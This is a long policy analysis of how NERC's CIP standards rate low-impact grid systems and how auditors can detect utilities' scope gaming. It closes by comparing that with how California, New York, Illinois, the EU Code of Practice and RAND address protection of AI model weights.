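Most low-impact substations and generation sites belonged to companies that also had medium- or high-impact systems. The 654 utilities with only low-impact systems had just 3% of the substations and 23% of the generation sites. NERC had expected the companies with higher-rated systems to extend their new supply-chain precautions to their low-impact sites voluntarily. Some planned to, but others said they would leave those sites out, especially when buying from vendors that did not supply their higher-rated systems. Among the utilities with only low-impact systems, some said they would do nothing about supply-chain risk because no rule required it.

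The tier is also becoming more important. NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026) found that most of the technology that runs generation, transmission and balancing is now outside the medium and high tiers. One reason is the growth of solar, wind and battery sites, which are usually much smaller than the coal and nuclear plants NERC had in mind when it set the 1,500 MW threshold. Many previously exempt solar and storage operators had to register with NERC by May 15, 2026, according to pv magazine USA's *NERC inverter-based resource registration initiative enters final stretch for asset owners* (2026).

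### How the duties grew

Version 5, which FERC approved in 2013, required utilities to have policies for low-impact systems on four subjects, including physical security and electronic access. It specified no particular controls for these systems and gave auditors no objective way to judge whether a utility had done enough. In Order No. 791, FERC told NERC to address this but let it choose the method. FERC approved the resulting controls in 2016, in *Revised Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards*.

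| Standard | What it added for low-impact systems | Status in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Version 5 | Policies on four subjects | Approved November 2013 |
| Revisions to version 5 | Specific security controls | Approved January 2016 |
| CIP-003-9 | Controls on vendors' remote access | Approved March 2023, enforceable since April 1, 2026 |
| CIP-003-11 | Login for remote users, protection of login details in transit, detection of malicious traffic from any source | Approved March 2026, enforceable at a later date |

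A small solar plant maintained by an outside company illustrates what the last two versions change. The older rules required the plant's owner to block all but necessary network traffic. Owners typically do this with a list of approved addresses, according to NERC's *Low Impact Criteria Review Report* (2022). If an intruder takes over the maintenance company's computer, the firewall lets the intruder in because that computer's address is on the list.

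CIP-003-9 requires the owner to know when a vendor is connected, be able to cut the connection, and detect malicious traffic from vendors. CIP-003-11 extends detection to all traffic into and out of the site. It also requires remote users to log in, so connecting from an approved network address is no longer enough.

These changes have taken years. NERC's staff recommended the vendor controls on the basis of the 2019 survey, and the board endorsed them in February 2020. FERC approved them three years later (Morgan Lewis, *FERC Approves Vendor-Focused Cybersecurity Protections for Low-Impact Systems*, 2023) and gave utilities another three years to comply. NERC filed CIP-003-11 in December 2024. FERC's approval took effect on May 26, 2026, but utilities' deadline for complying depends on NERC's implementation plan.

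Two individuals, Tammer Haddad and Michael Ravnitzky, told FERC that CIP-003-11 was incomplete. Haddad argued that, under the standard, a utility could detect an intruder without having to respond. He cited Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against US infrastructure whose attackers stay in networks for a long time. Ravnitzky wanted the standard to set deadlines for responding and to require utilities to separate networks, so that an intruder could not move from a low-impact system to a more important one.

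FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) acknowledges that the standard does not explicitly require a response unless a system is disrupted. FERC approved the standard anyway, noting that utilities must already have incident response plans and that NERC intends to write better guidance. This leaves a gap, because an intruder preparing a coordinated attack would try not to disrupt anything until every site was ready.

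CIP-003-11 also does not require multi-factor login. NERC's reviewers pointed out in 2022 that an attacker could use one stolen password to reach many low-impact sites, but they recommended only that remote users authenticate. NERC's roadmap now calls for multi-factor login as well. In July 2026, Texas RE (2026), the Regional Entity for most of Texas, still presented it as a recommendation.

Utilities do not always meet the low-impact requirements that already apply to them. ReliabilityFirst's *Cyber Security* lists "insufficient commitment to low impact CIP programs" as one of four themes from its audits and the violations utilities reported themselves in 2024. The page does not give the number of violations, but the finding is a reason not to judge the tier's security by its written requirements alone.

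### How many small plants equal one large one?

CIP-002 rates power plants site by site. A 300 MW plant is far below the 1,500 MW threshold, but five of them reach it:

5 × 300 MW = 1,500 MW

If an attacker shuts down all five plants in the same Interconnection at once, the grid loses as much generation as it would if the attacker disabled a medium-impact system at one large plant. The five plants may have different owners, none of which has to provide medium-level protection or knows which vendors the others use.

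The attacker doesn't have to succeed everywhere. Suppose a maintenance company has remote access to 20 of these plants, with a total capacity of 6,000 MW. An attack through that company that works at only a quarter of them is enough:

20 × 0.25 × 300 MW = 1,500 MW

Five plants is a minimum, however, because it assumes that all of them are running at full output. A solar farm that goes offline at night, for example, takes no power from the grid. The plants would also have to stop close enough together that operators could not replace them one at a time. Even then, losing 1,500 MW would not necessarily cause a blackout, since operators normally hold about that much in reserve.

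The 2019 survey suggests that attackers could reach many low-impact sites remotely. Among utilities with only low-impact systems, two-thirds of locations had external connections. More than half of all low-impact generation sites allowed third parties electronic access, which NERC called "even more concerning" than the access at substations. The survey didn't cover which third parties had access, so it can't show whether one vendor could reach five plants or 500, the most important question for a coordinated attack. The *Supply Chain Risk Assessment* by EPRI, the electric industry's research institute, recommended more research on weaknesses that low-impact systems share.

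CIP-002 adds sites together when it rates control centers, because someone who takes over a center can command every plant it runs. The same reasoning applies to a vendor's support center with access to many plants, but CIP-002 doesn't rate that center unless the vendor also operates the plants and has to register with NERC.

### Why did NERC leave the ratings unchanged?

In August 2019, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the analysis behind the thresholds had not considered a coordinated cyberattack on targets in different places. An attacker could choose a combination of sites that each fell below the threshold, and a response would be harder to organize because the damage would be spread out. GAO said that FERC could not know whether the thresholds were right, though it did not say they were wrong. It recommended that FERC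 assess the risk of such an attack and then decide whether to change the thresholds.

FERC agreed, and in 2020 it opened an inquiry that covered coordinated attacks. It closed the inquiry in July 2025 without ordering a change to the thresholds. By then NERC had filed CIP-003-11, and Davis Wright Tremaine reports that FERC considered this and other work sufficient reason to stop.

NERC's review began after an attack on a software supplier. In May 2020, NERC's board adopted CIP-002-6, which would have let transmission control centers with 6,000 points or fewer count as low impact. That December, the security company FireEye revealed that attackers had compromised Orion, a network management program made by SolarWinds. Orion needs broad access to the networks it manages, which can include those that utilities use to run equipment. In February 2021, the board withdrew CIP-002-6, saying that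 recent events warranted caution about any rule that would put more systems in the low tier. It also asked for a study of whether the low-impact criteria should change.

The review team had 15 members, ten from industry groups and the rest from NERC and FERC. They ranked eight methods of coordinated attack by how easy, likely and damaging each would be. Unauthorized remote access and malicious software ranked highest. Simultaneous break-ins at several sites were among the lowest because they require many people.

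NERC's team could have recommended changing the impact criteria, applying certain requirements only to riskier systems, or adding requirements for the whole tier. It kept the criteria and recommended new requirements for low-impact sites with external routable connectivity. These requirements became the three main additions in CIP-003-11. The team reasoned that each low rating is correct by itself because the grid can survive the loss of any one small plant or substation, whether to lightning or a cyberattack. The additional danger is that an attacker could reach many sites at once, most likely remotely.

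This resembles the N minus 1 argument that FERC rejected in 2008, but the team used it only to justify the ratings and dealt with coordinated attacks separately. The team's recommendations match the risks it ranked highest.

The review is less convincing as an answer to GAO. The team's rankings were judgements, and it did not calculate how many sites an attacker would need or how much generation a shared vendor could reach. It did not know how many sites communicated over the public internet, so it said the overall risk from those sites was unknown. In 2025, FERC asked whether it should order NERC to study newer threats to low-impact systems. NERC and the main industry associations objected that this would duplicate existing work, and FERC dropped the idea.

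The control-center rule that the board withdrew in 2021 has returned in CIP-002-8 with the same 6,000-point threshold. NERC can argue that CIP-003-11 will better protect the low tier this time, but that depends on which standard takes effect first. If utilities have until after July 1, 2028 to comply with CIP-003-11, some control centers could move down to the low tier before the new protections become mandatory.

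### Do published thresholds help attackers?

In 2011, while considering version 4, FERC warned that an adversary could also use published bright lines to identify assets that lack mandatory protection. Anyone can read Attachment 1, and a power plant's capacity is rarely secret. An attacker could list plants just below 1,500 MW and expect most of them to have weaker security than a plant just above that threshold.

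The thresholds help an attacker guess which plants have weaker security, but some guesses would be wrong. Some owners protect small plants well without having to, while a segmented 2,000 MW plant may have only low-impact systems.

Keeping the criteria secret would be impractical because more than a thousand utilities have to apply them. Letting each utility write its own method again would make ratings harder to predict, but those methods missed important assets. It would be better to raise the minimum level of protection, so that an attacker gains less from knowing that a site is in the low tier. Designations by planners and Reliability Coordinators also help because they depend on grid studies, so an outsider cannot work them out from a plant's size.

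### What have attacks on small sites done?

In December 2015, attackers used the control systems of three Ukrainian distribution companies to open circuit breakers at dozens of substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers for several hours. This is one of the clearest examples of a blackout caused by an attack on many small sites. Because the attackers worked through the companies' control systems, it is stronger evidence for protecting control centers than for protecting each substation. Many of the substations would also have been too small to count as part of the BES in North America.

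The attack on Poland on December 29, 2025 is closer to the danger NERC described. Attackers hit more than 30 wind and solar farms and a large heat and power plant on the same day. According to CERT Polska, the national cyber incident response team, the attackers damaged equipment that linked the farms to the distribution network's operator. The operator lost communication with the farms, but they kept generating power and no blackout followed.

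The Polish case shows that an attacker can reach dozens of small sites in one operation, but not that they can turn that access into a large loss of power, which may require a different kind of control over the equipment. Losing communication is still a physical risk, because an operator who cannot see or adjust dozens of plants has fewer options if something else goes wrong at the same time.

### The case for leaving most sites low

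The main argument for a large low tier is that utilities have limited attention. Version 5 brought millions of devices under the CIP standards, according to NERC's 2022 review. If utilities had to list and track each one at every small substation, they would have less time for the control centers from which an attacker could do the most damage. In the review's words, "a focus on everything is a focus on nothing". Applying controls to a whole site avoids most of this work, since one well-run firewall can protect every relay behind it.

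Cost is another reason to add a few controls before changing ratings. FERC estimates that the paperwork for CIP-003-11 will cost about $15,000 per utility over three years, or $25 million for the whole industry. Adamski estimated that protecting one entire plant at the medium level would cost more than $1 million a year. If he is right, moving 25 plants up a tier would cost as much in one year as the paperwork costs the whole industry in three. The comparison is rough, because FERC's figure leaves out equipment and Adamski's has little evidence behind it, but the difference is large enough to support adding controls first.

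Industry groups also argue that small utilities already do more than the rules require. *Managing Cyber Supply Chain Risk*, from NRECA, the association of rural electric cooperatives, describes a white paper based on interviews with nine utilities that belong to NRECA or the American Public Power Association. It concludes that utilities with only low-impact systems can and do take suitable precautions with suppliers. The interviews show that this is possible, but nine utilities chosen by their own associations are weak evidence of what the rest do. NERC's much larger survey found that some utilities had no plans for such precautions.

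The arguments against moving the whole tier up to medium are strong, but they are weaker against stricter rules for the few connections that reach many sites. CIP standards already limit some requirements to systems with a particular feature, such as vendor remote access. NERC could add a requirement that applied only when one outside company or account could reach plants totaling 1,500 MW or more. No single plant owner could tell when that was the case, so NERC would first have to find out which vendors have access to which plants, which its 2019 survey did not cover.

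## Can auditors find wrongly excluded systems and tell avoidance from risk reduction?

A utility may wrongly rate a medium-impact system as low or overlook it entirely, and no outsider has to approve the rating first. When FERC considered outside review in 2012, industry associations replied that NERC and the Regional Entities could already examine a utility's approach during an audit. Auditors have since found many kinds of categorization mistakes. But audits are poorly suited to finding devices that nobody has listed, and their published results rarely show why a utility left something out.

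### Why omissions are hard to find

Auditors usually start from the utility's own lists. FERC staff request documents, interview employees, watch them follow procedures and inspect equipment. According to FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025), the staff inspect devices "identified by the registered entity" as high, medium or low impact, and for some requirements they test only a sample.

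If a utility skips a patch check on a listed device, the auditor can see the gap in the device's records, but a device missing from the list has no such records to alert the auditor.

A larger sample does not solve this. Suppose 100 of a utility's systems should be medium impact but its list contains only 90. An auditor could test all 90 without finding any of the missing ten. If the auditor instead picked 20 at random from an independent inventory of all 100, the sample would have about a 90% chance of including at least one missing system. Auditors could build part of that inventory from network diagrams, purchase records or a walk through the site.

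The problem is worse for low-impact systems because CIP-002 requires a list of sites but not of the systems at each one. If a utility wrongly rates a substation's systems as low, the auditor may see only the substation's name.

In *The Lighthouse*, his column for ReliabilityFirst, Lew Folkerth explains that a utility can protect everything at a low-impact site or only the low-impact systems. If it protects only those systems, he advises keeping a list of them, even though CIP-002 does not require one. Without the list, auditors cannot be reasonably sure that the utility is protecting the right devices.

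A utility that protects the whole site can identify the site without listing the devices in it. This may be the safer choice, since it covers devices the utility might have overlooked, but it leaves the auditor with no list to compare against the medium-impact criteria.

### A penalty scale that ignored missing assets

NERC assigns each violation a severity level, which helps determine the penalty. The scale it proposed in 2011 for version 4 treated a missing list of critical assets as a severe violation but assigned no severity to a list that left out a qualifying asset.

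The severity scale for critical cyber assets had a similar gap. A utility committed a severe violation if it recognized that a device was critical and then left it off the list. The scale assigned no severity if the utility never recognized the device as critical, so a utility that looked carefully but recorded its findings badly was worse off than one that hadn't looked.

FERC proposed closing both gaps, and NERC and the utility PG&E agreed. After NERC added the word "complete", leaving out one asset was treated as seriously as having no list.

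The correction apparently never affected an audit. FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Version 5 Reliability Audits* (2017) shows that staff audited utilities against version 3 for the period up to June 30, 2016, and against version 5 after that, so they never applied version 4.

The sliding scale in CIP-002-8 is fairer to a large utility that overlooks one device among thousands. But it puts a single omission in the lowest severity level, even if the omitted system is the most important one.

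### What FERC's audits found

FERC staff have led audits of several utilities each year since fiscal year 2016, with staff from NERC and the Regional Entities. They publish the lessons without naming the utilities. FERC's *2024 Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2024) lists earlier lessons, and categorization appears in every year from 2017 to 2023 except 2018 and 2022. It came up again in 2024 and 2025. The table shows the main problems that staff described or warned against.

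| Year | Problem | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Leaving small generators out of a control center's total | Center rated low instead of medium |
| 2017 | Poor records of fuel, water and other support systems | Shared system missed |
| 2019 | Counting only the company's own plants when rating transmission facilities | Substation serving another company's large plant rated too low |
| 2020 | Misapplying the weighted-line test | Substation in the wrong tier |
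| 2021 | Not considering the misuse or degradation of a device | Device left out because its loss alone seems harmless |
| 2023 | Rating one system instead of the whole plant under criterion 2.6 | Rest of the plant stays low |
| 2023 | Overlooking the software that runs virtual machines | Central system left without protection |
| 2024 | Dividing one control center into several | Each part falls below 1,500 MW |
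| 2025 | Leaving out small generators again | Center rated low instead of medium |

The findings on small generators in 2017 and 2025 concern criterion 2.11, the 1,500 MW test for generation control centers. That total includes generators too small to be part of the BES. A single 10 MVA generator is normally outside the BES, but 150 of them controlled from one center add up to 1,500 MVA. In 2017, staff attributed the omissions to "some confusion" about which generators counted.

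In 2025, staff again found utilities leaving out small generators. The companies involved operated more than 500 of them, with a combined capacity of over 1,700 MVA, or about 3.4 MVA each. FERC had published the answer eight years earlier, so confusion is a less convincing excuse. But small generators have multiplied since then, and some of these companies may have been applying the rule to them for the first time.

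The 2019 error is easier to make in good faith. FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2019) describes transmission companies that considered only their own plants when they assessed what would happen if their lines or substations failed. The rule also covers large plants owned by others, so a company needs information from its neighbors to apply it correctly.

FERC (2023) reports that some utilities listed their virtual machines but not the hypervisor, the software that lets one physical computer run several virtual machines. Someone who controls the hypervisor can usually control every machine on it. Staff said that a hypervisor should take the highest rating of anything it manages, even if it also runs office systems.

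FERC's staff also found utilities that had rated only one system at a plant designated under criterion 2.6. They did not say where these plants were, so it is unclear whether any had followed the advice that Adamski says NPCC gave in New England. Staff's technical reason for covering more of the plant was that, if voltage regulation is critical, other processes and control networks that the plant shares could interfere with it. An owner would have to rule out those connections before claiming that protecting the voltage regulator was enough.

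Correct categorization can also leave risks. In 2024, staff found advanced firewalls that could block all traffic if they failed, which might affect the grid within 15 minutes. The utilities had correctly classified these firewalls as access-control devices rather than BES Cyber Assets, so staff could only suggest extra protection.

The reports do not explain how staff detected each mistake. Several mistakes involve a plant's capacity, a line's voltage or the layout of a building, all of which an auditor can check without a complete list of devices. Others involve hypervisors and support systems, which are harder to spot from outside, so those findings suggest that interviews and inspections uncover some omissions. The reports do not show how many omissions these methods miss.

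The reports also give no penalties for these mistakes and no count of the utilities that made each one.

### What the violation counts show

FERC (2023) counted 39 filed violations of the CIP-002 categorization requirement from 2017 through 2021. The yearly number fell from 13 to two, according to RTO Insider's *FERC’s CIP Report Finds Fewer Issues Again*. NERC's 2025 registry listed about 43 US entities for each of those 39 violations.

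Some of the decline probably reflects better categorization. Utilities first had to apply version 5 in 2016, and many of their early mistakes would have come to light over the next few years.

But the count includes only what people found and filed, so it doesn't measure how many systems utilities had wrongly excluded. Audits in the following years still found basic categorization mistakes. FERC's total also doesn't separate violations that auditors found from those that utilities self-reported, a breakdown that would help show how well audits find omissions.

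### How to separate error, risk reduction and gaming

When a system is out of scope, an auditor can start by comparing what an attacker could do before and after the utility changed the equipment or its rating. The comparison has to cover every route to the equipment, not just the one the utility closed. If the attacker can now do substantially less, the utility has reduced risk by removing a route or limiting the consequences of an attack.

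If the attacker can do about as much as before, the auditor has to ask whether the utility chose the arrangement to lower its obligations or made an error, such as overlooking a device or misreading a criterion. A utility was gaming the scope if it deliberately lowered its obligations without a comparable reduction in risk.

The table applies this test to segmentation, serial conversion and blackstart withdrawal.

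| Change | Attacker before | Attacker after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner gives each half of a 2,000 MW plant separate controls, passwords and laptops | Can stop 2,000 MW through one system | Can stop 1,000 MW through one system | Risk reduction |
| Owner splits the network but keeps one workstation that programs every unit | Can stop 2,000 MW | Can stop 2,000 MW through the workstation | Error or gaming |
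| Utility removes the IP link to a relay | Can command the relay remotely | Must visit the site or compromise something staff carry there | Risk reduction |
| Utility adds a serial converter that passes on every command | Can command the relay remotely | Same | Error or gaming |
| Owner withdraws a blackstart unit that the grid still needs | Can prolong a blackout by disabling the unit | Can prolong a blackout without attacking the unit | Gaming if the aim was to avoid obligations |

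If a plant is segmented, the auditor should also check for shared passwords and software flaws that would let one attack stop both halves. Auditors have a practice guide for reviewing segmented plants, and Folkerth recommends it to owners who want to know what to expect.

A converter that requires a login reduces risk, but less than cutting the link would. Whether it justifies dropping background checks and stricter controls on remote users depends on how strong the login is.

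The blackstart case shows why the auditor has to look beyond the owner's equipment. After the owner withdraws a blackstart unit from the restoration plan, an attack on the unit matters less to the plan, but only because grid operators can no longer count on it. If grid operators have enough other units, or if the owner is retiring an old plant for unrelated reasons, the withdrawal is not gaming.

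Complying with CIP-002 is different from reducing risk. An owner can segment a plant in line with criterion 2.1 without making it much safer. A utility that isolates a critical system at a plant covered by criterion 2.6 may reduce risk and still violate the standard.

Auditors will find motive harder to establish than risk. Useful evidence includes design proposals, compliance budgets and emails from the time of the decision. It also helps to know whether the utility corrected similar mistakes at its other sites after someone pointed out the first.

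Auditors have little reason to report that a utility rated a system too high, because CIP-002 does not treat that as a violation. So although honest mistakes should sometimes produce ratings that are too high, a record containing only ratings that were too low is weaker evidence of deliberate avoidance than it may seem.

### The divided control centers

FERC's 2024 report comes closest to giving direct evidence of motive. Some utilities had used electronic access controls to divide one control center into several, each below 1,500 MW, although the parts shared a building and infrastructure. FERC's staff wrote that the utilities did this to "reduce the compliance risk" of medium-impact requirements.

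Staff also wrote that these utilities were "not fully aware" of the limits on segmentation. CIP-002 lets an owner segment the systems inside a power plant, but the definition of a Control Center covers "one or more facilities". Staff thought control centers inside the same physical boundary should count as one. The utilities apparently meant to reduce their scope but did not understand that this method broke the rules.

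The division may have made an attack somewhat harder, since an intruder in one part would have to get past the access controls to reach the next. But staff warned about shared infrastructure, such as a backup system. If an attacker could use that system to reach every part, the division would do little to limit the damage. An intruder inside the building might also be able to reach every part.

This was probably scope gaming if the shared systems left such a path open, even though the utilities thought the division was allowed. The report doesn't describe the connections in enough detail to be sure. It also gives only the staff's account of the utilities' motive and doesn't give the number of companies involved.

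### How common is deliberate gaming?

Good evidence shows that utilities deliberately reduce their regulated scope. Owners segment plants because criterion 2.1 allows it, and the divided control centers show that some have tried the same where the rules do not allow it. The evidence of gaming is much weaker. The interviews with compliance professionals show pressure to keep devices out of scope, and the 25% fall in blackstart resources has several possible causes.

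Most of the mistakes that FERC's reports describe look unintentional. A utility can easily overlook a hypervisor or another company's power plant without trying to avoid obligations. But the published record probably makes deliberate exclusions look rarer than they are, because a utility that discovers an honest mistake has more reason to report it than one that left a system out on purpose.

An illustrative calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose utilities have wrongly excluded 100 systems, 80 by mistake and 20 on purpose. They discover and report half of the mistakes but none of the deliberate exclusions. Auditors then find 10% of whatever remains:

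Mistakes on record: 40 + (0.1 × 40) = 44

Deliberate exclusions on record: 0.1 × 20 = 2

Deliberate exclusions make up 20% of the total but only about 4% of the 46 cases on record. The real reporting and detection rates are unknown, so this calculation can't correct the published figures.

Utilities also have reasons not to re-examine a low rating. In 2025, FERC's staff described companies that had used cloud services for low-impact systems, as the rules allow. When changes such as new assets raised those systems to medium impact, the companies could no longer show that they complied. A company in that position could avoid a costly redesign by not checking closely whether its systems still qualified as low.

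FERC-led audits cover only a few utilities a year, and their full results are confidential. Those results might show what individual companies knew, how auditors found each omission and whether any penalty followed. They would still miss some gaming, because a utility that lowers its obligations within the rules has committed no violation to record.

Categorization errors are a persistent problem, and some utilities arrange their systems to stay below the thresholds. At least a few have probably done so without reducing risk much, but the public record is too incomplete to show how common this is.

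## Which AI developer systems do current rules treat as protecting model weights?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have rules that mention the security of model weights. None sorts a developer's systems into tiers with fixed tests, as Attachment 1 of CIP-002 does for utilities. The developer mostly decides which systems count as protecting the weights, much as utilities chose their own critical assets under the first versions of CIP-002.

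### Where a developer keeps its weights

A trained model's weights are files of numbers. A computer has to load them into the memory of specialized chips to run the model, so a developer cannot simply lock away a single copy. Copies usually exist in several places:

- **Training clusters.** Thousands of chips hold the weights in memory while the developer adjusts them.
- **Checkpoints.** The developer saves the weights at intervals during training, so that a hardware fault does not ruin the whole run.
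- **Inference servers.** These answer users' requests, and each group of chips that runs the model needs a full copy.
- **Partners' clouds.** A developer that rents computers or sells its model through a cloud company may place weights in data centers it does not own.
- **Staff tools.** Researchers load weights to test, modify or study a model. Some tools give them the files, while others return only results.

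The copies add up quickly. Suppose a model has one trillion weights and each takes up one byte. A full copy is one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. If the developer saves four checkpoints a day during a 90-day training run and later serves the model from 200 groups of chips, it has made 560 copies:

(4 × 90) + 200 = 560

These numbers are illustrative, and a developer can delete old checkpoints. But a thief needs only one copy, and a checkpoint from the last days of training may be nearly as useful as the finished model.

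### Systems that control access to the weights

An attacker can also steal weights through a system that doesn't store them. For example, an intruder who takes over the system that sends new code to the inference servers could add a few lines that copy the weights to an outside address. The servers would run those lines as part of a routine update, without the intruder ever logging in to a machine that stores weights.

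Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a useful guide to such systems on its policy page. The guide is an October 2024 list of security controls that the company planned for more dangerous models (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic called the descriptions non-binding and wrote that many of the measures were already in place. The table matches some of these controls to the systems they protect. The example attacks in the table do not come from Anthropic.

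| System | How an attacker could use it | Control Anthropic planned |
|---|---|---|
| Logins and permissions | Give a stolen account access to the weights | Temporary access only, with a hardware device and an employee's approval |
| Code deployment | Add code that copies weights out | Mandatory code review |
| Research tools | Open the weight files through a tool meant for experiments | Tools without direct access to weights |
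| Outside software packages | Hide malicious code in a package that the developer installs | Scanning of all incoming packages |
| Employees' computers | Take over the session of someone who has access | Approved software only, automatic patching |
| Buildings | Plant a listening device or reach a machine in person | Regular sweeps for devices and intruders |
| Security logs | Erase the traces of a theft | Central logs, automatic alerts, fake weights as bait |

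Key management belongs with these systems, although Anthropic's list does not mention it. A thief cannot use an encrypted checkpoint without the key, so the service that issues keys needs as much protection as the storage.

CIP standards cover firewalls and login servers as "associated" devices because of what they protect. An AI developer could use the same idea, but would need a limit on which systems count. Anthropic planned to allow only approved software on every endpoint, which would include the laptops of staff who never work with models. Few people would want all the other controls on those laptops too. CIP-002 uses a 15-minute limit to exclude devices with only a remote effect. Weights have no obvious equivalent, because a theft can succeed even if it takes months.

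### The wording that three states share

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they approach ten subjects. One is using cybersecurity to "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders. The same words appear in the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

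All three laws cover the same models and companies. They define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used for later modifications. A developer must publish a framework only if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A start-up with $400 million in revenue that trains an equally capable model does not have to describe how it protects the weights. A cloud company that only hosts another developer's model does not have to either, so the laws reach its data centers only through the developer's framework.

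The shared wording mentions model weights but does not specify any systems. A developer could describe how it encrypts stored files, omit its code-deployment system, and still have described cybersecurity practices that secure weights. New York's law is slightly stricter because it requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject.

None of the laws defines "unreleased", which could mean two things. If weights stay unreleased until the developer publishes the files for download, the wording covers nearly every model that companies sell as an online service. If a model counts as released once customers can use it, the wording stops applying on launch day, when the developer copies the weights to its inference servers. The first reading is more natural, since "unreleased" describes the weights, and it better fits the laws' purpose. But the laws require developers to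 publish "the release date of the frontier model", which somewhat supports the second.

The phrase "modification or transfer" is also narrow. It does not cover an intruder who secretly runs the model on the developer's own servers, because doing so neither changes nor moves the weights.

Incident reports may not reveal a system that a developer left out. Under all three laws, theft of weights or unauthorized access to them counts as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Other kinds of reportable incident also depend on serious harm or on the model's own behavior. A developer could therefore have its best model stolen in full and have no duty under these provisions to tell the state.

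In New York and Illinois, a large developer that violates its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. It can also be penalized for not publishing a compliant framework, but a short description of weight security might be enough to avoid that. This gives the developer a reason to promise little. If the framework never mentions the code-deployment system, a state will find it hard to prove that the developer broke a promise to protect it.

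### What New York removed from its law

New York's governor signed an earlier version of the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025. That version required large developers to have a safety protocol with reasonable administrative, technical and physical cybersecurity protections, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The state could have argued that leaving the login system unprotected was unreasonable. That argument is harder to make under a law that only requires developers to describe their protections.

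The earlier version also counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the developer had spent at least $5 million on the distillation. Distillation trains a small model to reproduce the abilities of a large one. The current definition has no such provision. Training a distilled model may take far fewer than 10^26 operations, so its weights can fall outside the law even if it retains much of the original's ability.

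New York's governor signed the amendments to the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). They brought the law into line with California's and take effect on January 1, 2027. The governor had been concerned that parts of the first version were not specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). But neither version identified which systems to protect in order to secure model weights.

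New York could still specify more clearly which systems count as protecting model weights. The law creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which has regulated cybersecurity for almost a decade, and lets the office adopt rules and consider further reporting requirements. The office might use this power to ask developers to list the systems that protect their weights. A developer could object that the law is about transparency and does not let the office prescribe security controls.

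### What will Illinois's auditors check?

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires an outside audit. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required annual outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The audits would have started in 2030, to give the small industry of AI auditors time to grow, but the enacted law does not include them.

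Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. From January 1, 2028, large developers must publish a framework and hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance with the framework requirements. The developer pays the auditor but cannot make payment depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) advises developers to start looking for auditors before 2028.

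The law requires the auditor to report whether the developer "substantially complied" and to explain any material deviations, but it does not explicitly require the auditor to check whether the developer has identified every system that protects the weights. If a framework covers only storage and the developer protects its storage well, an auditor could reasonably find no deviation. Similarly, an auditor could test every device on a utility's list without knowing what is missing from it.

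Other parts of the law let a determined auditor examine more. The report must include a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, and the framework must describe how the developer uses industry-consensus best practices. An auditor could argue that leaving out the login system contradicts those practices. The auditor is also entitled to see all "materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, which could include network diagrams and access logs. But the law does not mention testing live systems, and the developer may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on its premises.

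Other governments are considering similar checks. DLA Piper (2026) reports that two members of Congress, one from each party, have circulated a draft that would have the federal government license and oversee the organizations that audit large developers. Virginia has told state officials to study whether such a system is feasible. Licensing could make auditors more competent and independent, but they would still need to know which systems to examine.

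### The EU's registry of devices

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes closer to an asset list. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, it requires signatories to keep a secure internal registry of "all devices and locations where model parameters [weights] are stored". Signatories must also prevent copying of the weights to devices they do not manage, and protect the weights in transit, in storage and in temporary storage. They must limit physical access to the "systems hosting model parameters" and inspect those sites for unauthorized people and devices.

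The registry would record the checkpoint storage and the partner's data center. It would not necessarily record the login system, the key service or the code-deployment system, because none of them stores weights. The Code deals with some of these routes through other measures. *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), by the Dutch organization ALLAI, lists reducing the risk that attackers exploit software flaws, preventing unauthorized network access and protecting against insiders.

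The required strength of these measures depends partly on the signatory's "Security Goal", which specifies the attackers it intends to stop. A signatory with a modest goal can justify weaker protection for a system that only a skilled attacker could exploit. The Code's minimum measures limit this freedom, and a regulator can compare the goal with what the model can do.

The chapter applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The EU's AI Act presumes this risk in models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US state laws, and sets no minimum revenue. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that the Code is voluntary. The Code offers developers a way to comply with the AI Act, which binds them whether or not they sign the Code. The Code does not make the registry public, but the Commission's AI Office enforces the Act's rules for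 these models, so it could ask a signatory to explain what its registry leaves out.

### RAND's security levels

The research institute RAND took a different approach in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues. They identified 38 ways to attack a developer's weights and defined five security levels by the strongest attacker that a developer can probably stop:

| Level | Attackers the developer can probably stop |
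|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, such as state agencies |
| SL5 | The top priority operations of the most capable of those institutions |

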